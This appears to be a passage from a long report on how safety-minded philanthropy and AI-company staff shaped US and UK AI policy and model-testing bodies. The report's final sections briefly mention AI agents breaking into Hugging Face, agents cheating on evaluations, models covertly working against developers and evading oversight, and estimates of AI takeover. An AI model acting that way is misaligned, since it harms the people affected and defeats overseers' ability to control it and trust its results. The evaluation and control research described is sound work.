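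People also disagreed about whether licensing would have helped those companies. Deborah Raji told Bordelon that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench them. Levine argued that rules on frontier models would instead burden rich companies and leave small ones alone. Among the companies' leaders, Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". If Open Philanthropy's network was promoting licences for Anthropic's benefit, it was contradicting Clark's public position.

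### How outside money pays for government staff

Many of these arrangements are legally based on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the federal government fill posts that need rare skills by borrowing people from universities and think tanks. Borrowed staff remain employed by their home institution, which usually continues to pay their salary. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and Bordelon both say the Act allows nonprofits to pay for fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies. Horizon was not the first to fund such fellows, and its defenders point to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also fund technology fellows in Congress.

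The Act covers arrangements that differ in who pays. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under FOIA to show how Benjamin Buchanan joined the Biden White House. Buchanan worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had moved to the White House and hired him under the Act to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

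Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid Buchanan's White House salary. This weakens the suggestion that a donor bought him a place in government, because the donor could not stop his pay. A fellow whose whole salary comes from a nonprofit is more exposed to a funder's influence, especially if the next job may also depend on the same funder. The records do support a different complaint, that Open Philanthropy's $97 million built the institution from which the White House drew both men, one of whom then hired the other.

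Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump have used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, so ties to CSET do not show that the think tank or its donors were giving orders.

An earlier case in the White House involved a donor with quite different views. Schmidt Futures was the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with large investments in AI companies. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, describes reporting by Politico's Alex Thompson on its links to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office. Schmidt Futures indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the office, where he became chief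 of staff, and it had similar arrangements for other staff. In December 2022 Thompson reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs across the administration.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". The comparison shows that the practice doesn't depend on effective altruism or fear of catastrophe, since any donor with money and willing experts can do it. If anything, Schmidt's personal conflict of interest was clearer. Moskovitz had promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and in 2025, according to the Examiner, he moved his stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity. He no longer stands to gain personally from the stake, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does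 well.

Ordinary lobbying was also far larger. According to Lazzaro, the five biggest technology companies together spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, the year Open Philanthropy set aside its $3 million for Horizon. But fellows work alongside the staff whom lobbyists have to persuade from outside, and they may brief a senator who doesn't know who pays them. Venkatasubramanian worried that such ties are "all kind of hidden", though Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

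Zwetsloot agreed that the arrangement was second best. He said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Bordelon found that supporters and critics agreed Open Philanthropy had filled a gap left by Washington's shortage of technical staff.

### RAND and the executive order

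Open Philanthropy also gave much larger sums directly to organisations that advise the government or take part in the debate. Bordelon's article lists these grants, among others:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | AI safety work, according to Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 | Founding the think tank |
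| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Continued funding |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | First group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |

RAND is a think tank that has long done research for the US government, and Matheny became its chief executive after leaving the White House. He could spend both RAND grants at his own discretion. In September 2023 he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company. A RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said the organisation had reviewed the post for conflicts and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

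RAND's staff had been pressing for licensing. In April 2023, the month of the first grant, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a policy network that another billionaire, Pierre Omidyar, had set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and that it was not a RAND report. He asked recipients to keep the proposal and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted to keep the proposal private because it was unfinished. That September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risk. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

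Two months after the Horizon story, Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most capable models to give the government information about their training and safety tests, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to develop safety guidelines. Senator Ted Cruz summarised Bordelon's findings in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He wrote that RAND's senior information scientist and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4.

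RAND did not deny taking part. According to the Washington Examiner's 2025 article, Matheny told staff shortly before the signing that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a coming executive action. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), Hiday said that RAND's job is to research important subjects and share the results. The two sides agree that RAND supplied material for the order but disagree about how much of it was in the final version. Comparing RAND's drafts with the signed text could settle the question.

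The claim that Open Philanthropy shaped the order through RAND goes further. Hiday told Bordelon that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis. This may well be true, since Matheny and Alstott do not seem to have needed persuading. Both had worked on technology in the Biden White House before the 2023 grants, and Matheny had launched a think tank with Open Philanthropy's money in 2019. But even with rules against interference, a donor can have a large effect by funding researchers who already share its concerns, because the money gives them more staff, more time and more chances to take part in policy discussions.

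The content of the order also bears on how much influence RAND had. Matheny and Alstott wanted licensing, but the order only required companies to report, not to show that a model was safe enough before training or releasing it. The White House may have listened to other people as well, or it may have lacked the power to do more, because a general licensing system would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress. Either way, experts from this community helped write a federal AI policy, and the result was much milder than the ban that critics fear.

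### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz acted on the reporting in 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. On 13 September he wrote to Matheny asking for a detailed account of RAND's part in the executive order. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government on it, who had recently been hired from the federal government, or who had been paid by other organisations since January 2021. He gave RAND two weeks to reply.

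The Senate Commerce Committee letter adds one piece of evidence to Bordelon's reporting, Cruz's claim that the order contains all six recommendations that Alstott had made to the Senate in September 2023. RAND's authorship of the section would explain this match, but so would the ideas being common at the time, and the letter does not compare the order with anyone else's proposals. The letter relies on Politico for most of its other claims about RAND's role and Open Philanthropy's money, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of them.

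Cruz also went further than his sources. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, although Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of its money. His larger theory was that the order would let the government control speech. He linked RAND's AI work to its earlier research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security, and he described the standards agency's safety standards as "woke". He feared that Open Philanthropy's grantees would use misinformation as an excuse to regulate. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had told Bordelon nearly the reverse, that they feared the grantees would make Congress forget about misinformation and bias.

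In other letters that year, Cruz asked federal agencies about staff recruited under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to work on AI. He wrote that there were "reasonable concerns" that these fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He also asserted that large AI companies were using them to advance an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. The Act plainly creates the first risk, but the second claim would need evidence that a company had asked for something and a fellow had delivered it.

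The Examiner's 2026 article comes closest to such a case. Buchanan helped design the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep export controls in place. The letter came after Buchanan had done that work, which is a problem for the theory. Anthropic and Buchanan may simply have agreed, as many security specialists did, that China should not have the best chips.

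### What became of the American policies

Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Examiner, his administration also rescinded the Biden rule on chip exports that Anthropic had asked it to keep. Congress never passed Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan. Even if a network of advisers had taken over Washington in October 2023, as Politico's headline put it, Trump reversed most of its gains.

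Some of the ideas have since returned under an administration that is openly hostile to effective altruism. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 May that Trump's team was close to adopting many Biden-era AI policies and that he was considering a new executive order. Two weeks later he dropped a planned order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played a key role in lobbying him not to sign it. By the autumn, however, the White House was telling developers to hire outside auditors.

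The return of these policies suggests that they do not depend on Open Philanthropy's fellows. Officials who owe the funder nothing can decide on similar measures after seeing more capable models. But they may also have borrowed from earlier proposals by the funder's grantees, and reports of what the administration considered do not show which explanation is right.

The documented cases probably overstate philanthropy's share of the influence on AI policy and understate the share held by opponents of regulation. Reporters could map Open Philanthropy's influence because it publishes its grants and Horizon lists its fellows. When a billionaire appeals directly to the president, as in the May episode, the public may learn of it only if someone talks to a journalist.

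### Sunak's advisers and the Frontier AI Taskforce

The first reports were about Britain. In September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". A month later Bordelon wrote that researchers with ties to effective altruism and a focus on long-term risk now largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

Sunak, then prime minister, had set up what soon became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It had an initial £100 million of public money, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, which let it act quickly and with delegated authority. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, helped to design it in the spring of 2023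 and also represented Sunak in preparing an international summit on AI safety. According to Time, Clifford was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies.

Two publications that October looked at the experts around the taskforce. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, examined Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was deeply involved in effective altruism. The taskforce had arranged early or priority access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so any stake Christiano still had in OpenAI would have mattered. The Citizens could not establish whether he had one, which a published declaration of interests would have shown.

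The other links were more distant. According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two listed expert researchers, had studied under Yoshua Bengio and helped obtain a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Krueger's part in winning the grant connects him to the funder, but it is weak evidence of how he would judge a test result. The article also reports that Google had given Mila $10 million since 2016, about four times as much. Anyone who thinks grants to an institute compromise its former students should expect Krueger to favour Google at least as much as effective altruism.

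The UK government does not seem to have answered the charge directly. The closest it came was a report in which the taskforce described its own recruitment in 2023. The taskforce's advisory board combined specialists in national security and AI research with people from other fields, such as Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. A board like this can broaden the questions that a public body asks, but it has less effect on the range of answers if the technical researchers, who design the tests and interpret the results, come from a narrower group.

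Sunak's summit met at Bletchley Park at the start of November. He had announced it in June, just after hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed the one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as panicked. The Center for AI Safety had organised the statement a few months after receiving its Open Philanthropy grant. The donor is therefore linked to the statement, and the statement to the mood in which Sunak planned the summit. But the grant can't explain why so many scientists agreed to sign, and the statement got its force from their names.

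The summit also had no single agenda. Kamala Harris, then vice president, used her visit to argue that misinformation was one of the greatest threats AI posed to democracy. Cruz later quoted the remark to criticize her.

Sunak took a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. ACOBA, the official committee that vets former ministers' jobs, issued its advice in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The 2025 appointment is poor evidence of what he was thinking as prime minister in 2023, when he was also dealing with Anthropic's rivals, but it does show that movement between government and the AI companies includes a former prime minister.

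### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary in the Labour government, told the chair of a parliamentary committee after the renaming that "Security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child abuse already happen, so the list goes well beyond the long-term risks that critics had complained about in 2023.

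The AI Security Institute's funding does not fit the charge well, because the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and runs on public money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. The same package included up to £200 million in free use of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this was for a separate biosecurity laboratory. The institute also funds outside researchers, and says it is mobilising more than £15 million in grants for them. Some researchers in the field therefore have a funder other than Coefficient Giving, although they may hesitate to criticise the institute.

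The institute's staff fit the charge better, especially in its commercial form. Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before she joined the institute in October 2023, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). She became its chief technology officer, leading the government's technical work on testing AI models, and in 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in November.

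The institute has few other sources of people with this experience. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that in 2024 the institute asked for help in hiring some of the most sought-after people in their fields, whose expectations about recruitment came from outside government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, find it remarkable that the institute has attracted them, because it pays less than private companies. Someone who takes a pay cut to test AI models for the government probably cares a lot about the risks. Such a person is less likely to take a bribe and more likely to have strong prior beliefs, so the low pay counts against the commercial version of the charge and slightly supports the ideological one.

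The institute depends on the companies for access to their models. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it can test one before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and it has no authority to stop a release.

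The institute does have growing influence over how others test models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free evaluation software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry's standard tool. They also want the institute to help set the requirements that private testing firms must meet before they can assess AI in critical infrastructure. The Treasury has moved some way towards this by saying that the new £120 million will partly fund the development of technical standards. If Parliament ever passed an affirmative safety requirement, these standards would be an obvious starting point for a regulator.

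## What happened when the charge reached the US government's AI standards office?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is the closest thing the US government has to a standards office for frontier models, and the charge has had practical consequences there. Members of Congress questioned the office's choice of research partners in 2023, staff reportedly objected to one of its senior experts in 2024, and the Trump administration has since changed its name, mission and leadership.

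The administration removed an expert it distrusted and then took closer control of the office, so this history is useful mainly as a test of that remedy. It doesn't show whether safety experts would set a criterion that no developer could meet, because the office has never had the power to set a binding one.

### An office that cannot stop a release

The Biden administration founded the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurement methods and standards but does not regulate companies. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported similar agreements with Google DeepMind,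 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

All of this testing is voluntary. The office can tell a developer and other agencies what it found, but it cannot forbid a release.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, also describes these reviews as voluntary. The order gave much of the work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The process covers models above that threshold, which may still be safe enough to release.

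The government did restrict some models that month, but by other means. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to end foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the company then took the models offline entirely. The White House said it had first threatened export controls after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. That complaint was about who could use the model, and did not require anyone to decide whether the model was safe enough. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor, which called the new reviews "nominally voluntary". Developers may therefore feel they have little choice, but the pressure comes from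 export law and the White House, not from experts at the standards office.

### The House committee's letter

The first challenge came from the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. On 14 December 2023 six of its members, including the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the agency about research awards it was planning for the new institute. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) described the dispute. NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that the agency intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. They then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

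The letter did not name either group. Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico that one was RAND, which had received Open Philanthropy money that year and helped with Biden's executive order. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research that had not gone through peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

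The six members complained that NIST had been secretive about the awards, and that outside groups working on AI safety often "fail to provide evidence of their claims" and disagree about basic definitions. Both complaints would have applied even if RAND had received no money from effective altruists, and ordinary scientific procedure, such as open competition and peer review, could have addressed them. The anonymous policy specialist went further, saying that the existential risk community did not meet the standards of measurement science because it used no benchmarks. An employee of a large AI developer might have their own reasons for wanting less research on the dangers of AI, but the complaint about benchmarks fairly described the field's difficulty in 2023.

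The committee did not want to get rid of the institute. Two months later, Lofgren joined a bipartisan request for an additional $10 million for it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Tech Policy Press reported that the committee later approved a bill to establish in law a centre for AI research and evaluation. The letter is therefore an example of people raising a version of the charge to improve the office's procedures.

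### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom Britain's taskforce had also consulted. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not say whether they worked at NIST. According to them, the order to appoint Christiano came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and officials had rushed him through hiring. Staff feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future should have priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

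It is unclear whether anyone left. Ars Technica (2024) looked for public statements from NIST staff who were thinking of resigning and found none, and the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. Some commentators still treated the reported threats as fact. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) called them a mutiny and linked Christiano, RAND and the institute as parts of one campaign by people who believe that AI "will become conscious and wipe out humanity". Christiano, as quoted by Ars Technica, worried that people would put AI systems to work everywhere and that the systems might then turn against them, a danger that has nothing to do with consciousness.

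Raimondo confirmed the appointment that April. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), Christiano would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that threaten national security. He would also contribute guidance on running such tests and reducing the risks. The job was technical and influential but did not include deciding which models companies could release.

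Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment, telling VentureBeat that Biden's executive order had asked the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. Christiano had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also started the evaluation project that became METR, now the best-known outside evaluator. His experience with evaluation was a good reason to hire him, but it also supports the premise that the available experts come from one community, because the same person started that project and became the government's head of AI safety.

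Kaushik also sympathised with the reported objectors. He said that NIST was used to careful measurement and that testing general-purpose models for "hypothetical risks" was new. He thought Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would make the agency lose its best scientists.

The linguist Emily Bender, who thinks talk of AI doom distracts from existing harms, blamed the executive order more than she blamed Christiano. She told Ars Technica that the order had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios", and that Christiano's appointment followed from this. Kaushik and Bender disagreed about the value of the institute's work, but both thought the order had largely determined it. If they were right, replacing Christiano with another scientist would have changed the institute's priorities less than his critics hoped.

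Christiano's published views partly test the claim that belief in catastrophe leads to impossible standards. He had put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, though he described the numbers as guesses that often changed. He also wrote that the current risk was low enough for companies to continue, rather than halt immediately, if they had a "sufficiently good plan" for noticing and responding to greater danger. In 2023 the nonprofit he founded had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and found it "ineffective" at copying itself and surviving without human help.

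Christiano's high estimate of the long-term danger did not stop him from judging that work on existing models could continue. But his condition doesn't specify what counts as a good enough plan, and as models became more capable, a sceptic might well have accepted a weaker plan than he would.

The rest of the leadership team came from more varied backgrounds. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had run research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, was to bring in the views of civil society. But Christiano was in charge of designing the tests, and the others had less influence on how strict the tests would be.

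### A new name and a new mission

Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office, and reports of coming layoffs soon followed. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that cuts would deprive the country of "the eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI.

The institute survived, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards." But developers had always been free to ignore the institute's guidance.

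The office's testing work changed less than this language suggests. Its new instructions were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Christiano's job description had already covered most of these under national security. The word "demonstrable" could exclude the risk that AI escapes human control, which worries the AI safety community most. But the office has continued to study some related problems. For example, its page on the NIST website features research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

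The office was also to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This last duty gave an office of technical experts an official position on regulation. Critics of Christiano had feared that his private beliefs would influence the tests. The instruction to oppose foreign rules could also influence them, although that instruction is public.

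Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), saw the core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had reason to encourage the administration to keep the office open. The testing agreements of May 2026 support his view, since by then the administration was expanding the kind of work the Biden-era institute had begun.

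### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the office, but he was out after four days. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing his onboarding. According to a Washington Post account cited by MeriTalk, the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

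Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer (Khanna, 2026).

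None of these accounts mentions effective altruism, so Burns's removal is weak evidence that the government acted on the ideological version of the charge. His case looks closer to the commercial version, because someone who recently left a developer may favor that company. But a government worried about that would also have asked about his time at OpenAI, and it could have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's models instead of removing him. The reports instead describe an administration that did not want someone from a company it was fighting. That objection is about political loyalty, which is not part of either version of the charge.

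The two kinds of distrust may have overlapped. In June a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between itself and the administration. By September a memo in the White House described the company's founders as builders of the effective altruist network. But both statements came after Burns had left, and they do not show why the White House objected to him in April.

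His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. His background in government science should have satisfied anyone who objected to effective altruists or to people from AI companies. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026) that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Fall out as well. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

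The reason for Fall's departure is disputed, so it would be unfair to call it a second purge. But the office's problems did not end under a director without Burns's background. Later directors will also know that the White House can remove them within days, and may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it.

### Fewer published evaluations

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the office to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) reports this, citing the Wall Street Journal. The office was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work the office was already doing.

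There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and the directive came as concern grew about hacking and biological weapons. The Republican senator Ted Budd accepted the need to protect national security, but he asked the White House to let the office publish as much of its research as possible. He argued in his letter that open findings help outside researchers and AI companies (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

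The pause was partial. In July the office and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained that the office no longer reported on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to study both under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

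Budd and Khanna cite only evaluations of Chinese models. The administration can easily approve a report that criticises a foreign rival, and readers learn little from it about how the office judges American developers. If officials can choose which findings to release, even accurate reports may together give a misleading picture.

### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the office's senior officials, who would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the testing centre. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

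By then the office had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name matches an order, reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House arrangement was informal. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the office's staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the standards office's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Chuck Schumer had announced up to $10 million to set it up in March 2024, so its funding had barely grown while the number of large developers it had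 agreed to test rose from two to at least five. The budget gap with Britain may show in the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on several recent models list vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American one.

Some people who see the move as an opportunity told the Associated Press that staff closer to Trump might gain more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to overlook, and a president who hears its warnings can act on them faster than an expert writing voluntary guidance. A president also answers to voters, unlike a NIST scientist.

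Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. If the charge was that experts depended too much on a few donors and companies, moving them under the president could restore the companies' influence, because a developer that persuaded the president would have less need to persuade the people running the tests. The administration has already shown that it can stop the office from publishing, though evidence that it had altered results would be much more serious.

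Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for a law making the office a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk. Such a law would make the office harder to abolish, but it would not protect the director or the office's results unless it also covered dismissal and publication.

The new system is also harder for outsiders to check. Before June 2026, someone who distrusted the office's experts could read their public reports and look for mistakes. Under Trump's order, the most important tests of hacking ability are classified, and the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The agencies running those tests may have no ties to effective altruism, but a sceptic could not tell whether their judgements were any better.

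## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier models?

While the US government was taking more of its model testing out of public view, the leading AI companies began to give private evaluators access. Dario Amodei proposed such access in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In the passage Gyges quotes, he asked every frontier developer to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not its rivals followed.

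Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that the company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The proposal led to disagreement over who should evaluate the models. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top companies. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to get involved. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, argued that many evaluations measure only performance and not how often a model writes insecure software. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly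 picked AI safety specialists. The main exception was the consulting firm Accenture.

These evaluators don't set legal standards, but a regulator that needed experts to judge frontier models would probably start with them. Their ties to donors and developers are therefore good evidence of how independent the regulator's experts would be.

### What the evaluators do and who pays them

METR studies the most advanced AI agents, mainly to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began by measuring what agents can do on a computer, and now also examines whether agents take actions that nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. The funders METR lists on its website include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and several pooled funds.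 A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade oversight. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

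Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Unlike METR, it generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids it to accept grants or investments from those companies, or fees that depend on the result. Staff with a financial interest in a company must also stay out of its evaluation.

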